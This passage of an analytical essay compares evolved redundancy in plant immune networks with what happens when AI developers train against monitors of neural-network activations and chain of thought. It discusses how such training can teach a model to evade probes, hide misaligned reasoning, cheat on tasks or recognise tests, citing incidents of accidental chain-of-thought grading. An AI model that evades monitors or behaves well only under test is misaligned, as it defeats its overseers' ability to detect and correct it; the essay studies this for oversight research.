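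The four sectors also account for about 80 percent of the immunity that follows detection of flagellin, a protein in the whip-like tails of bacteria. Several sectors amplified one another in the flagellin response, and Tsuda and colleagues expect that a parasite could do substantial harm by disrupting just one. They also say that well-adapted parasites usually overcome this response by interfering with its signals, but get past the AvrRpt2 response by avoiding detection. Parasites may leave the AvrRpt2 response's signals alone because compensation makes attacking them useless, as the defensive hypothesis would suggest. But the flagellin response faces more interference, so if interference selects for compensation, the flagellin response should have evolved more compensation than the AvrRpt2 response.

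### A network that conceals its parts

In *The highly buffered Arabidopsis immune signaling network*, Hillmer, Tsuda and colleagues (2017) studied gene activity during the flagellin response. They treated the same 16 types of plant, plus one that can't detect flagellin, with a fragment of the protein. They measured gene activity at seven times over 18 hours, using 357 tissue samples.

The four sectors affected how 5,189 genes responded. Of these, 2,977, or 57 percent, showed no significant change from the normal response in any single knockout, and 1,564 showed none in any double knockout either. Hillmer and colleagues counted only changes of at least twofold, so some of these genes may have changed by less. Still, a researcher who used only single knockouts would have missed the network's influence on more than half the genes it helps control.

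A single knockout can make a promoter look like an inhibitor. Jasmonic acid promotes salicylic acid, but it also turns down PAD4, which promotes salicylic acid too. Plants without the jasmonic acid sector made slightly more salicylic acid than normal, because the increase from PAD4 outweighed the loss of jasmonic acid's contribution. That result alone suggests that jasmonic acid inhibits salicylic acid. Its promoting effect was visible in plants without PAD4, where the jasmonic acid sector was necessary for the rise in salicylic acid.

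Hillmer and colleagues avoided such mistakes by starting with plants that lacked all four sectors and restoring them in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added sector, so 20 sectors would have required more than a million types of plant. The method was practical only because they had grouped a large network into four sectors. It also assumes that removing a sector doesn't rewire the rest of the network.

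Compensation may conceal the network from parasites as well as from scientists. *The fog of war* (Tyler, 2017) explains how this could slow a parasite's evolution. If a parasite makes a protein that disables one sector of the network and the plant compensates, the protein brings little benefit, so selection barely preserves its gene. A mutation that let the protein attack a new sector would also bring little benefit. Researchers who delete the gene from the parasite may wrongly conclude that it has no role in infection.

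This protection is weaker than the fitness valley in Chastain and colleagues' model, because failed tampering does the parasite little harm. The delay it causes parasites depends on how much energy the useless proteins take to make and how often mutations destroy their genes.

Neither plant experiment tested why the compensation evolved. Both used a single laboratory strain, without comparing it to a relative that had faced fewer parasites. Hillmer and colleagues write that the network must withstand random noise but "more importantly" the loss of parts to parasites, which they argue from function and did not measure. They also note that researchers have mapped gene interactions across the whole yeast genome by measuring effects on growth. If compensation is common even in networks for ordinary growth, finding it in an immune network is not by itself evidence of past attacks.

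### Which proteins parasites attack

Biologists have studied where parasites interfere by testing which plant proteins the parasites' proteins bind to. In 2011, they compared the bacterium *P. syringae* with *Hyaloperonospora arabidopsidis*, a fungus-like parasite. The two last shared an ancestor more than a billion years ago. The biologists tested both parasites' proteins against about 8,000 *Arabidopsis* proteins inside yeast cells and found 165 targets, 18 of them shared by both parasites. If the parasites had picked targets at random, they would have had about 320 targets, with less than 1 percent shared.

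Many of the shared targets were hubs. Only 15 proteins in the plant's network had more than 50 known partners, and 14 of them were targets of at least one parasite. But a protein that binds to many others is likely to bind to some parasite proteins by chance. When the researchers allowed for this, only five of the 14 hubs bound to more parasite proteins than expected. A later analysis found that large hubs made up just 6.5 percent of all known targets.

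The shared targets affect infection. The researchers disabled 17 of them, one at a time. Nine of these knockouts made the plants more vulnerable to *H. arabidopsidis*, and at least six made them more resistant. The increased resistance suggests that the parasite uses some of these proteins, as hijacking would require.

Later work mostly supports these findings. Weigelworld's *CHM: Convergence of pathogens on common host proteins* (2014) reports that adding a powdery mildew fungus and testing 124 mutant plants showed that proteins with more parasite attackers were more likely to affect immunity. *EffectorK, a comprehensive resource* (2020) combined data from five parasites and again found that they tend to target well-connected proteins, though most targets were specific to one parasite. *Symbiont-host interactome mapping reveals effector-targeted modulation of hormone networks* (2023) raises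 the possibility that some shared targets are general points of contact between plants and microbes, including helpful microbes. If so, a microbe that binds to a well-connected protein wouldn't necessarily be attacking the plant.

These maps show where pressure on the host probably falls, but little about how signals evolved in response, and the hubs remain highly connected. One way plants seem to defend likely targets is by attaching immune receptors to them, so that tampering with a target triggers an immune response. Consistent with this, seven of the 15 large hubs bound to fragments of immune receptors. This defense can protect a hub without making its signal more complicated.

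### Backup receptors and the parasites that disable them

The immune receptors of potatoes, tomatoes and their relatives provide the most direct evidence that redundancy can defeat interference. Many of these receptors are sensors that detect a parasite and then activate a helper protein, such as NRC2, NRC3 or NRC4. The helper starts a response that usually kills the infected cell and contains the infection. The review *NLR receptors in plant immunity* (2023) explains that many sensors can share one helper, and one sensor can often use several.

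Derevnina, Contreras and colleagues (2021), in *Plant pathogens convergently evolved to counteract redundant nodes*, tested 165 proteins from six parasites on the leaves of a tobacco relative. Five of the proteins blocked cell death triggered by one of two sensors. Two of those five, one from a parasitic worm and one from the organism that causes potato blight, disabled NRC2 and NRC3 but not NRC4.

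A sensor called Rx, which detects potato virus X, allowed a direct test of redundancy because it can use any of the three helpers. Neither of the two parasite proteins stopped Rx from working in ordinary plants. When Derevnina and colleagues also reduced the plants' NRC4, both proteins blocked the response and the virus spread. NRC4 was therefore a working backup against proteins that real parasites make. A sensor that depends on NRC2 and NRC3 lacked this backup and failed against both proteins.

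The experiment was still artificial, because the researchers made the leaves produce the worm and blight proteins and then infected them with an unrelated virus. Derevnina and colleagues call it speculation that parasites selected for the redundancy. They also point out, as a complication, that a sensor called Rpi-amr1 protects plants against potato blight even though it requires NRC2 and NRC3, which the blight protein can disable.

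Redundant helpers may also be easier to set off by mistake. Derevnina and colleagues made permanently active versions of all three, and each one caused cell death without any parasite present. A parasite that feeds on dead tissue would need to activate only one of them. The earlier calculation showed the same weakness in signals for which any one messenger is enough.

Derevnina and colleagues found no sign that the blight protein binds to the helpers. But according to the review *Molecular mechanisms of plant NLR activation and signalling* (2026), newer structural work shows the protein wrapped around three units of NRC3, which prevents them from forming the six-unit ring that starts the immune response.

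In at least one case, a helper became resistant through a much simpler change than adding a backup, and that change did not require rewiring the network. In *Helper NLR immune protein NRC3 evolved to evade inhibition*, Sugihara, Kourelis and colleagues (2025) tested 11 helpers from four plant species against the worm protein. The worm protein disabled NRC3 from potato but not from tomato or pepper. Most of the difference came from one amino acid where the worm protein binds. Changing it made potato NRC3 more resistant, and the reverse change made pepper and tomato NRC3 more vulnerable, though the effect was smaller in tomato. Sugihara and colleagues reconstructed ancestral sequences and inferred that a resistant form evolved more than 19 million years ago.

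### Complexity that grows because losses do more harm

Redundant networks could also have evolved for reasons unrelated to parasites. Soyer, who later modeled parasites with Salathé, proposed one such reason with Bonhoeffer in *Evolution of complexity in signaling pathways* (2006). They simulated pathways that started with three proteins and that mutations could enlarge, shrink or rewire. The pathways grew even though selection favored those that produced the required response and did not reward complexity.

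Pathways tend to grow because selection removes deletions more often than additions. Suppose mutations add and delete proteins equally often, but 80 percent of additions leave the response intact and only 20 percent of deletions do. Harmless additions will then be four times as common as harmless deletions, and the pathway will tend to grow. Soyer and Bonhoeffer also found that pathways usually ended up smaller when selection was more stringent, so a pathway with an easy task could become more complicated than one with a demanding task.

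This rival explanation accounts well for the size of networks, but less well for how effectively they compensate for a lost protein. In Salathé and Soyer's simulations, mutation without parasites left networks with almost no tolerance to losing a protein. But deletions were more common than duplications in those simulations, so they didn't test the conditions most favorable to growth.

### Dependencies that accumulate without benefit

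In constructive neutral evolution, parts come to depend on one another even though the dependence never helps the organism. Suppose protein $A$ does a job alone, and protein $B$ happens to bind to it and hold it in shape. A mutation that makes $A$ unstable would be harmful without $B$, but does no damage when $B$ is present, so it can spread by chance. Once it has spread, the job requires both proteins. Many different mutations can make $A$ depend on $B$, while only a few can restore its independence, so dependencies tend to accumulate.

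One example is a pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic. The pump includes a ring made of two kinds of protein in most animals but three in fungi. Biologists reconstructed an ancestral protein and found that it could replace two of the modern fungal ones in yeast. After the ancestral gene duplicated, each copy's protein lost the ability to fit certain positions in the ring, so yeast now needs both to do what one protein once did.

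The helper receptors may have evolved in a similar way. *Diversification and deployment of PRR and NLR immune receptors in potato* (2026) traces the network to a single sensor and helper more than 100 million years ago. After a helper gene duplicated, each copy could lose its ability to work with some sensors as long as another copy still worked with them. *Subfunctionalization of NRC3 altered the genetic structure of the Nicotiana NRC network* (2024) describes helpers that are partly interchangeable and partly specialized, as we would expect partway through this process. Parasites need not have caused the process, but they could have influenced which copies survived.

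Constructive neutral evolution explains fragile complexity much better than it explains redundancy. It produces systems that fail when they lose any one part, so it can't easily account for the compensation in *Arabidopsis*. But it can produce a signal that requires several messengers at once, which some versions of the parasite hypothesis also predict.

### Noise and information

Chemical signals are noisy because cells often contain only a few copies of a molecule, and the number varies by chance. If a cell averages $k$ independent copies of a signal, the random error falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so four copies halve it. Extra components could be useful for this reason alone.

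Extra signals can also carry more information. For a signal with a ratio $S$ of signal variance to noise variance, the standard formula for the most information it can carry, in bits per use, is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+S).$$

With $S = 3$, one signal can carry 1 bit, four averaged copies of it can carry about 1.85 bits, and four independent signals can carry 4 bits. Selection for reliability therefore favors repeating a message, while selection for information favors using independent signals.

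Plants need to distinguish between kinds of parasite because some feed on living tissue and others kill it first, and a response that stops one kind can help the other. Tyler describes earlier work suggesting that the four immune sectors form a switch with different settings for these threats. If so, the sectors may suppress one another because the plant has to choose between responses, and compensation may be a side effect.

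### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true of the same network. Del Giudice allows that some defenses against parasites may have first evolved for other functions. For example, a spare receptor might arise by accidental duplication and survive because a parasite later disabled the original. Determining what parasites added therefore requires cases where the explanations make different predictions.

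| Explanation | What it predicts that the parasite hypothesis does not | A comparison that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions do more harm than additions | Pathways grow even without interference, and more when selection on their output is weak | Pathways with similar exposure to parasites but different demands on their output |
| Constructive neutral evolution | Extra parts become essential without making the signal harder to hijack, especially in small populations, where chance matters more | A modern system and its simpler reconstructed ancestor, with and without the parasite's proteins |
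| Robustness to noise | Identical copies are enough, and redundancy increases as molecules become scarcer | Equally noisy pathways with different exposure to parasites |
| More information | Complexity increases with the number of situations the organism has to distinguish | Related species that make the same distinctions but face different amounts of interference |

Identical copies are a particularly useful test because they reduce noise but offer little protection from parasites. Backups such as NRC3 and NRC4, which do the same job with different binding sites, fit the parasite hypothesis better. They aren't decisive evidence, since duplicated genes also diverge by chance.

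Researchers comparing pathways would need to estimate each pathway's past exposure to parasites or control it in breeding experiments. Current levels of attack would not be enough, since a successful defense reduces them.

So far, the plant evidence shows that parasites interfere with internal signals and that compensation or redundancy can defeat some of that interference. It also shows that a compensating network can mislead scientists who remove one part at a time. Nobody has shown the hypothesis's central claim, that parasites caused the compensation to evolve. The case for animal hormones and nerve signals is weaker still, because it doesn't even have an experiment comparable to the one with NRC4.

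Helper receptors are a promising source of the missing evidence. Species in the potato family have between 7 and 21 helpers, while *Contrasting evolutionary patterns of helper and sensor NRC NLRs in lettuce* (2026) describes a simpler network in lettuce. Researchers could compare the number of interchangeable helpers in each species with the number of parasite proteins that disable them, using unrelated gene families to correct for general differences in duplication. They could also rebuild an ancestral network with fewer helpers and put it in a modern plant. If it responded to parasites as well as the modern network did, but did worse when a suppressing protein was present, the extra helpers would have a clear defensive advantage. Dating the duplications and the parasite proteins could then show whether the suppressing proteins already existed when the extra helpers spread.

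## When monitoring a neural network acts as selection

Biologists can't rerun the evolution of a plant's immune network to find out what selected for its backups. The developers of a neural network wrote its training procedure, so they can check whether a monitor's readings ever affect the weights. Often the readings have no effect on them, and then the monitor exerts no selection.

### What reads a network and what writes to it

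The obvious way to apply the biology is to treat the network as the host and its activations as the internal signals. Several things could then be the parasite.

| What acts on the network | Reads or writes? | Closest biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads | Gut bacteria that sense stress hormones |
| Steering | Writes, from inside | A worm that raises a gammarid's serotonin |
| Ablation | Writes, by silencing a part | A worm protein that disables a plant's helper receptor |
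| Adversarial input | Writes, from outside | A fluke that provokes an immune response and gets the behavior that comes with it |

Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a network's activations while it runs, to push its output in a particular direction. An adversarial input is a text or image designed to make the network go wrong. Its sender can't change the activations directly and can only affect them through the same input channel as any other user.

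The theorem by Chastain and colleagues depends on failed tampering being harmful, so it doesn't apply to a probe that only reads. The gut bacteria that read their host's hormones are a better comparison, but they put pressure on the host only through what they do afterward.

### How a monitor's score reaches the weights

Let $M$ be a monitor's score, which is higher when the activations $a$ look more suspicious. Developers who want training to lower that score can add it to the loss:

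$$L(w) = L_{\text{task}}(w) + \lambda\, M\big(a(w)\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. For any one weight $w$, the gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial w} + \lambda \sum_j \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial w}.$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the second term vanishes. Two training runs with the same starting weights, data and random choices will then produce the same network, even if a probe monitored only one of them.

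Even when $\lambda$ isn't zero, the monitor's term doesn't contribute to the gradient of every weight. On a given input, weights in layers after the one the probe reads can't change what it reads, so $\partial a_j/\partial w$ is zero for them. The slope of a yes-or-no alarm is also zero almost everywhere, so the developers have to use the continuous score behind the alarm instead.

Suppose the monitor is a simple probe with $M = \sum_j v_j a_j$ and an alarm threshold $t$. The slope $\partial M/\partial a_j$ is just $v_j$, so training pushes each activation in proportion to the probe's own weight on it. The smallest change in the activations that silences the alarm has length

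$$\frac{M-t}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

and lies entirely along the probe's direction $v$. In a layer of 4,000 units, the other 3,999 independent directions can stay as they were, and the information the probe was looking for may still be in them. The network might instead stop computing whatever the probe detects. Both lower $M$ equally well, and nothing in the formula favors the second.

The effect of training against a probe depends heavily on whether the probe changes during training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the arguments about using monitors in training, quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who expects that developers could probably train a new probe that works after training against a frozen one. He worries more about retraining the probe every 100 steps or so, which seems likely to produce representations that are hard to probe at all. This is the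 closest thing in AI training to the arms race in the biological hypothesis, because the model and the probe both keep adapting.

### Monitors in a reinforcement-learning reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt at a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did if the reward was high. In the simplest version, the update after an attempt $y$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(R_{\text{task}}-\lambda M\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_w(y)}{\partial w},$$

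where $p_w(y)$ is the probability that the network produces $y$. No gradient passes through the monitor here. It supplies only a number, so it could be another language model or even a person.

This is closer to natural selection than the previous case, because some attempt has to evade the monitor by chance before training can reinforce evasion. *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* notes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning to cheat in ways the reward would favor, because they never happened to try them. That gives less protection when a language model can evade the monitor just by leaving out a sentence, which it will often do by chance.

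A monitor can also become part of the reward by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *Investigating the Consequences of Accidentally Grading CoT during RL* reports that an automated scan found such grading in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic Repeatedly Accidentally Trained Against the CoT, Demonstrating Inadequate Processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect three models.

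OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, mostly agreed in *A Review of "Investigating the Consequences of Accidentally Grading CoT during RL"*, but pointed out that even a very small signal could be harmful. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader penalized only those mentions, it would penalize 15 of every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) OpenAI's tests might not detect it if the model learned to stop mentioning such a goal.

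Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on how long training lasts. Redwood Research assumes, as a rough guide, that a weak signal's effect grows in proportion to the number of attempts. If the chain of thought accounts for one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation of reward, a billion attempts have about the same effect as 100,000 attempts in which the chain of thought accounts for all of it. AI companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they do, so outsiders can't finish the calculation.

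Keeping the monitor out of the reward doesn't completely protect the chain of thought, because training on a model's final outputs can also change how it reasons. Redwood Research thinks this effect may well matter more than the accidental grading did.

### Choosing among finished models

Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. They could run a monitor on 16 of them and release the one with the lowest score. The monitor's verdict then affects which weights survive, so this counts as selection, but it is very weak. Picking one item out of 16 conveys at most

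$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits},$$

the equivalent of four yes-or-no answers for the whole training run.

| Where the verdict goes | The most it can convey |
|---|---|
| The loss | A separate number for every weight that affects the reading, at every step |
| The reinforcement-learning reward | 1 bit per attempt for a pass-or-fail verdict, or about 0.011 bits if the monitor flags 1 attempt in 1,000 |
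| A choice among 16 checkpoints | 4 bits in total |
| Nothing until training is over | 0 bits |

These figures are upper limits, and much of what a gradient conveys is redundant. But if each step conveyed only one useful bit, 100,000 steps would still convey 100,000 bits. Even in Redwood Research's scenario, where the grader sees 15,000 of every million attempts, its verdicts could convey about 170 bits per million attempts.

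Choosing among 16 checkpoints can also select only from what training has already produced. If $q$ is the average chance that a checkpoint evades the monitor, the chance that the chosen one does is at most $16q$. An elaborate disguise that appears in one checkpoint in a million therefore has at most 16 chances in a million of being released. Gradient descent has no such limit, because each step starts from the result of the last and can build the disguise gradually. Checkpoints from a single run also tend to resemble one another, which narrows the choice further.

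MacDermott, in *Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training Against One*, works through a related example. Developers have a list of training ideas, of which only 10 percent produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. They also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. If they discard every model that fails and try another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned:

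$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=0.5$$

If the test is part of the loss instead, and a small change in the weights is enough for a misaligned model to pass it, MacDermott expects the proportion of aligned models to stay near 10 percent. Training would mostly make detectable misalignment undetectable.

Discarding models still selects for evasion. In this example, misaligned models that pass the test make up 9 percent of all models but half of those that survive it. However, the share of aligned models grows about as much, and the test doesn't create new evaders. The benefit of discarding models shrinks quickly if the test is poor or alignment is rare. MacDermott calculates that if 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that training ideas probably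 succeed or fail together, so trying more of them would help less.

A monitor used only after training can block a reply or alert a person, but it doesn't change the weights. The model may respond differently when its prompt mentions a monitor, but that response comes from weights it already has. Selection begins again if developers train a later model on the outputs that got past the monitor.

### The slower loop

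When a model fails its tests, developers usually change the training and try again. Over several generations of models, this can resemble breeding. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* argues that AI development is likely to meet the standard conditions for natural selection. Each generation inherits mostly the training recipe, along with data that earlier models generated.

This loop can accumulate changes, which a single choice can't do. If developers pick the best of 16 recipes in each of ten rounds, basing each new set on the previous winner, their choices can convey up to 40 bits of information, enough to single out one possibility in about a trillion. Few developers could afford 160 full training runs, but they can repeat the later, cheaper stages of training much more often.

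Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a loop in which developers audit a model in many ways, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind part of the training, and repeat until the warnings stop. Each round applies "a bit of selection pressure" against the audits. The essay suggests that a large set of excellent, varied audits might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three audits could fail after a handful.

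A simple calculation helps explain why many rounds should worry the developers. Suppose each round has a chance $g$ of producing an aligned model that passes and a chance $e$ of producing a misaligned one that passes. The first model to pass is misaligned with probability

$$\frac{e}{g+e},$$

however many rounds came before it. In MacDermott's example, $g$ and $e$ are both 9 percent. But with those chances, fifty failures in a row would happen only about once in 20,000 times. Developers who saw fifty failures should conclude that their estimates were wrong, and perhaps that none of their methods produces aligned models. Their fixes may also raise $e$ over time if they aim each one at the warning they have just seen.

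*The Behavioral Selection Model* says that developers who keep finding bad behavior may end up training on tasks very similar to their own tests, which can teach a model to behave well in tests or to recognize them. It says this seems to have happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It adds that developers' tests can also oppose the training reward. For example, a model that cares only about reward can fail a test that openly offers a high reward for doing harm, even though ordinary training favored that model.

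Most of these tests examine behavior, so they put little direct pressure on how a network represents information. The loop would affect representations more if developers kept or dropped recipes based on what their probes could read. That could make networks easier to read, because developers would likely drop a recipe if no probe could read its models.

### How training differs from natural selection

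Gradient descent and blind mutation are more closely related than they seem. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between Neuroevolution and Gradient Descent*, analyzed a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight and then decides whether to keep the change. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss. If the loss rises by $\Delta L$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$. For very small mutations with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average change in a weight is

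$$-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

which is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

The proof applies to a single network and doesn't cover populations that exchange information or mutations that change a network's layout, both of which occur in biological evolution. Blind search is also inefficient in a large network. If it keeps only changes that don't raise the loss, the formulas imply that for a billion weights, the random part of a typical step is about 56,000 times as long as the average movement downhill. A gradient therefore lets a network adapt to a monitor included in the loss much faster than mutation would. It also favors a small, local change aimed at that monitor, which makes general complexity less likely.

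The method of search can affect representations even without a monitor. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared two networks that generate the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient descent. The evolved network was fairly well organized inside, while the trained one had a disorganized structure, termed a "fractured entangled representation" in the paper. The task was very simple, and the two searches differed in more than their use of gradients. Still, the comparison shows that a network can have tangled representations without having evaded a monitor.

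Natural selection also works on a varied population, while training usually follows one network. In Salathé and Soyer's simulations, robust wiring was closely associated with populations with many variants. A single network lacks that source of new designs, so it is less likely to evolve elaborate defenses. Every copy of a released model also has the same internal code, so an attack on one copy works on all of them. *The Behavioral Selection Model* describes a kind of competition within a single network, in which different computations gain or lose influence during training. But these computations share weights and don't reproduce separately, so they are a poor substitute for a population.

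Another difference is that the same developers usually control the network and the monitor. They can freeze the monitor, keep a second monitor out of training, or return to an earlier checkpoint. They can also reverse the pressure by rewarding activations that a probe reads easily, which no parasite does for its host. The outcome therefore depends heavily on their choices, and monitoring does not always make networks harder to read. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers' control is imperfect, and they have much less control over outsiders who send adversarial inputs.

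Finally, a parasite gains at its host's expense, but a monitor and a network have no conflict of interest unless training creates one. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) explains when it does by splitting the reward into a part that depends on the model's final output and a part that depends on its written reasoning. The two parts conflict when reasoning that scores well can't describe the computation that produces a high-scoring output. For example, they conflict when training rewards cheating on a coding task but penalizes reasoning that admits to it.

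If the monitor instead rewards reasoning written entirely in capital letters, the model can write in capitals that it is about to cheat. Kaufmann and colleagues call these rewards orthogonal and expect them to leave the reasoning as readable as before. When good reasoning necessarily improves the output, the rewards are aligned, and readability should improve. Rewards can conflict even when the monitor isn't looking for bad behavior. In one of their tasks, a penalty on length led a model to abbreviate its reasoning until it was ambiguous. The biological prediction therefore applies mainly when training rewards a network for something the monitor penalizes.

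### The monitor as an immune system

When a monitor's verdict counts against a model, it may make more sense to reverse the roles and compare the monitor to an immune system and the model to a pathogen. The monitor removes the variants it recognizes, and those it misses survive.

This reversed mapping makes a different prediction, because a pathogen doesn't need complicated internal signals to escape an immune system. It can change or hide the few features that the immune system detects, or imitate something harmless. Some viruses make imitations of the host's own cytokines, and the parasites in Kamiya and colleagues' simulation escaped the host's receptor by no longer matching it. By analogy, a monitored model should come to resemble a harmless one in what the monitor measures and change little elsewhere. The calculation for the simple probe gives the same result, because the smallest evasive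 change lies along a single direction.

Evading a monitor doesn't require planning. *The Behavioral Selection Model* argues that a computation inside a network has no deliberate control over how it looks to a probe, so intelligent deception should be harder inside the network than in written reasoning. It also allows that unintelligent changes in the activations could fool a probe, much as viruses evade immune systems without intelligence.

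The reversed mapping also has weaknesses. An immune system benefits from destroying a pathogen completely, whereas developers want to keep nearly everything a model does. Cancer may be a closer comparison, since tumors grow from the body's own cells and the immune system tends to leave behind the tumor cells it can't recognize. Monitoring can also lead a model to stop the harmful behavior, which is what developers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts pushes partly toward better thoughts and partly toward bad ones that are harder to detect. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports both effects, with the second appearing when training went too far.

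Treating the network as the host still fits adversarial inputs and steering better. Both interfere with the network's signals and can make it perform badly, so training that includes them may favor networks that keep working under interference. Spreading a function over many units could help a network do this, but imitating harmless activations wouldn't.

The two mappings also predict different failures in monitoring tools. If a network has only learned to mimic harmless activations, it should fool the monitor used in training and others much like it, but a newly trained probe should still find the information those monitors miss. If the network's representations have become more complex in general, new probes should also have trouble finding it.

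When developers keep retraining the monitor, the predictions start to converge. Each new probe finds another direction that still carries the information, and training then pushes the network to remove it. If the network still needs the information for its task, it may end up with a combinatorial code that simple probes can't read.

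## Kinds of distributed representation and what each one hides

A combinatorial code is only one of the things researchers mean when they call a representation distributed, and some of the others are easy to read. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separated two ideas that share the name: composition, in which several features together describe one thing, and superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French. Predictions about monitoring need a finer division, into five kinds:

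1. Spare copies: several units each carry the same information.
2. A spread direction: a feature has one direction of its own, but many units contribute to it.
3. Superposition: a layer stores more features than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions.
4. A combinatorial code: only the combination of several units is informative.
5. A moving encoding: the units that carry a feature change during training, while the network's behavior stays the same.

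A layer with 4,000 units has 4,000 activations, which give a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a set of fixed proportions in which the activations change together. One network can have all five kinds of distributed representation at once.

### One bit stored two ways

Suppose a layer stores one bit, $b$, which is 0 or 1 equally often. In one design, four units each hold a copy of $b$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The next layer averages the four values, which halves the noise's standard deviation to 0.25, and reads a 1 if the average is above 0.5.

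| What the next layer receives | How often it reads the bit correctly |
|---|---|
| One copy alone | 84 percent |
| Four copies | 98 percent |
| Four copies, one of them fixed at its average value of 0.5 | 96 percent |
| Four copies, one of them forced to the wrong value | 88 percent |

A probe can average the copies too, which raises its accuracy from 84 to 98 percent. But someone who ablates one unit at a time will see accuracy fall by only two points and may conclude that none of the four units matters.

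In the other design, two noiseless units $x$ and $y$ are each independently on half the time, and $b$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on.

| $x$ | $y$ | $b$ | A linear guess: 1 if $x+y>0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

Neither unit alone is informative about $b$, because $b$ is 0 or 1 equally often whatever that unit's value is. A linear classifier outputs 1 when $w_1x+w_2y$ exceeds a threshold $t$. To get the middle two rows right, it needs $w_1$ and $w_2$ to each exceed $t$, and to get the top row right, it needs $t$ not to be negative. But then $w_1+w_2$ also exceeds $t$, so it gets the bottom row wrong. A linear classifier can therefore get at most three of the four rows right. A probe fitted by least squares does worse, because neither unit correlates with $b$ and so it gives both a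 weight of zero.

A very small nonlinear probe gets all four cases right:

$$b = r(x+y) - 2\,r(x+y-1),$$

where $r$, known as a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

This code is easy to disrupt, however. Fixing $x$ at its average value of 0.5 makes the formula give 0.5 in every case, which erases the bit, and flipping either unit always reverses the bit. Forging a chosen value is harder, because forcing $x$ to 1 produces the value the attacker wants only when $y$ happens to be right, which is half the time. In the calculation with several messengers, requiring a combination also made a signal harder to forge but easier to block.

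So spare copies resist tampering but are easy to read, whereas the exclusive-or is easy to disrupt but hard for a linear probe to read. A network could resist both tampering and linear probes by storing four noisy copies of $x$ and four of $y$, but evidence that it resists one is not evidence that it resists the other.

### Directions that share units

A code can be simple even when its individual units look confusing. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two features that each have their own unit, then rotate the code by 45 degrees. The units now hold $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, so each unit responds to both features. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and adding or subtracting the units recovers each feature exactly.

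One way to measure how widely a direction $v$ spreads is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4},$$

which is 1 when a single unit carries the feature and 1,000 when 1,000 units share it equally. In the second case, ablating one unit removes a thousandth of the signal, while ablating the direction removes all of it. A linear probe works equally well in both cases.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a network writes a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that reads it best. If the network writes along a direction $w$ of length 1, a probe $v$ reads the right value when $v\cdot w=1$, so at an angle of 89 degrees $v$ must be about 57 units long. The paper also shows that the two directions must be nearly the same if both vectors have a length close to 1. When they are nearly at right angles, an excellent probe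 makes a poor steering vector, because pushing the activations along $v$ barely moves them along $w$.

In superposition, the features also outnumber the dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct the list. The networks arranged the features in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, and features went into or out of superposition abruptly as conditions changed. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

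Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one unit stores two features as $h=f_1-f_2$. Each feature is on with probability $p$. A nonlinear decoder reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second, and it fails only when both are on and cancel out. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 99 percent when each feature is on 1 percent of the time. A linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. Steering also has a side effect here, because raising $h$ to switch on the first feature suppresses the second.

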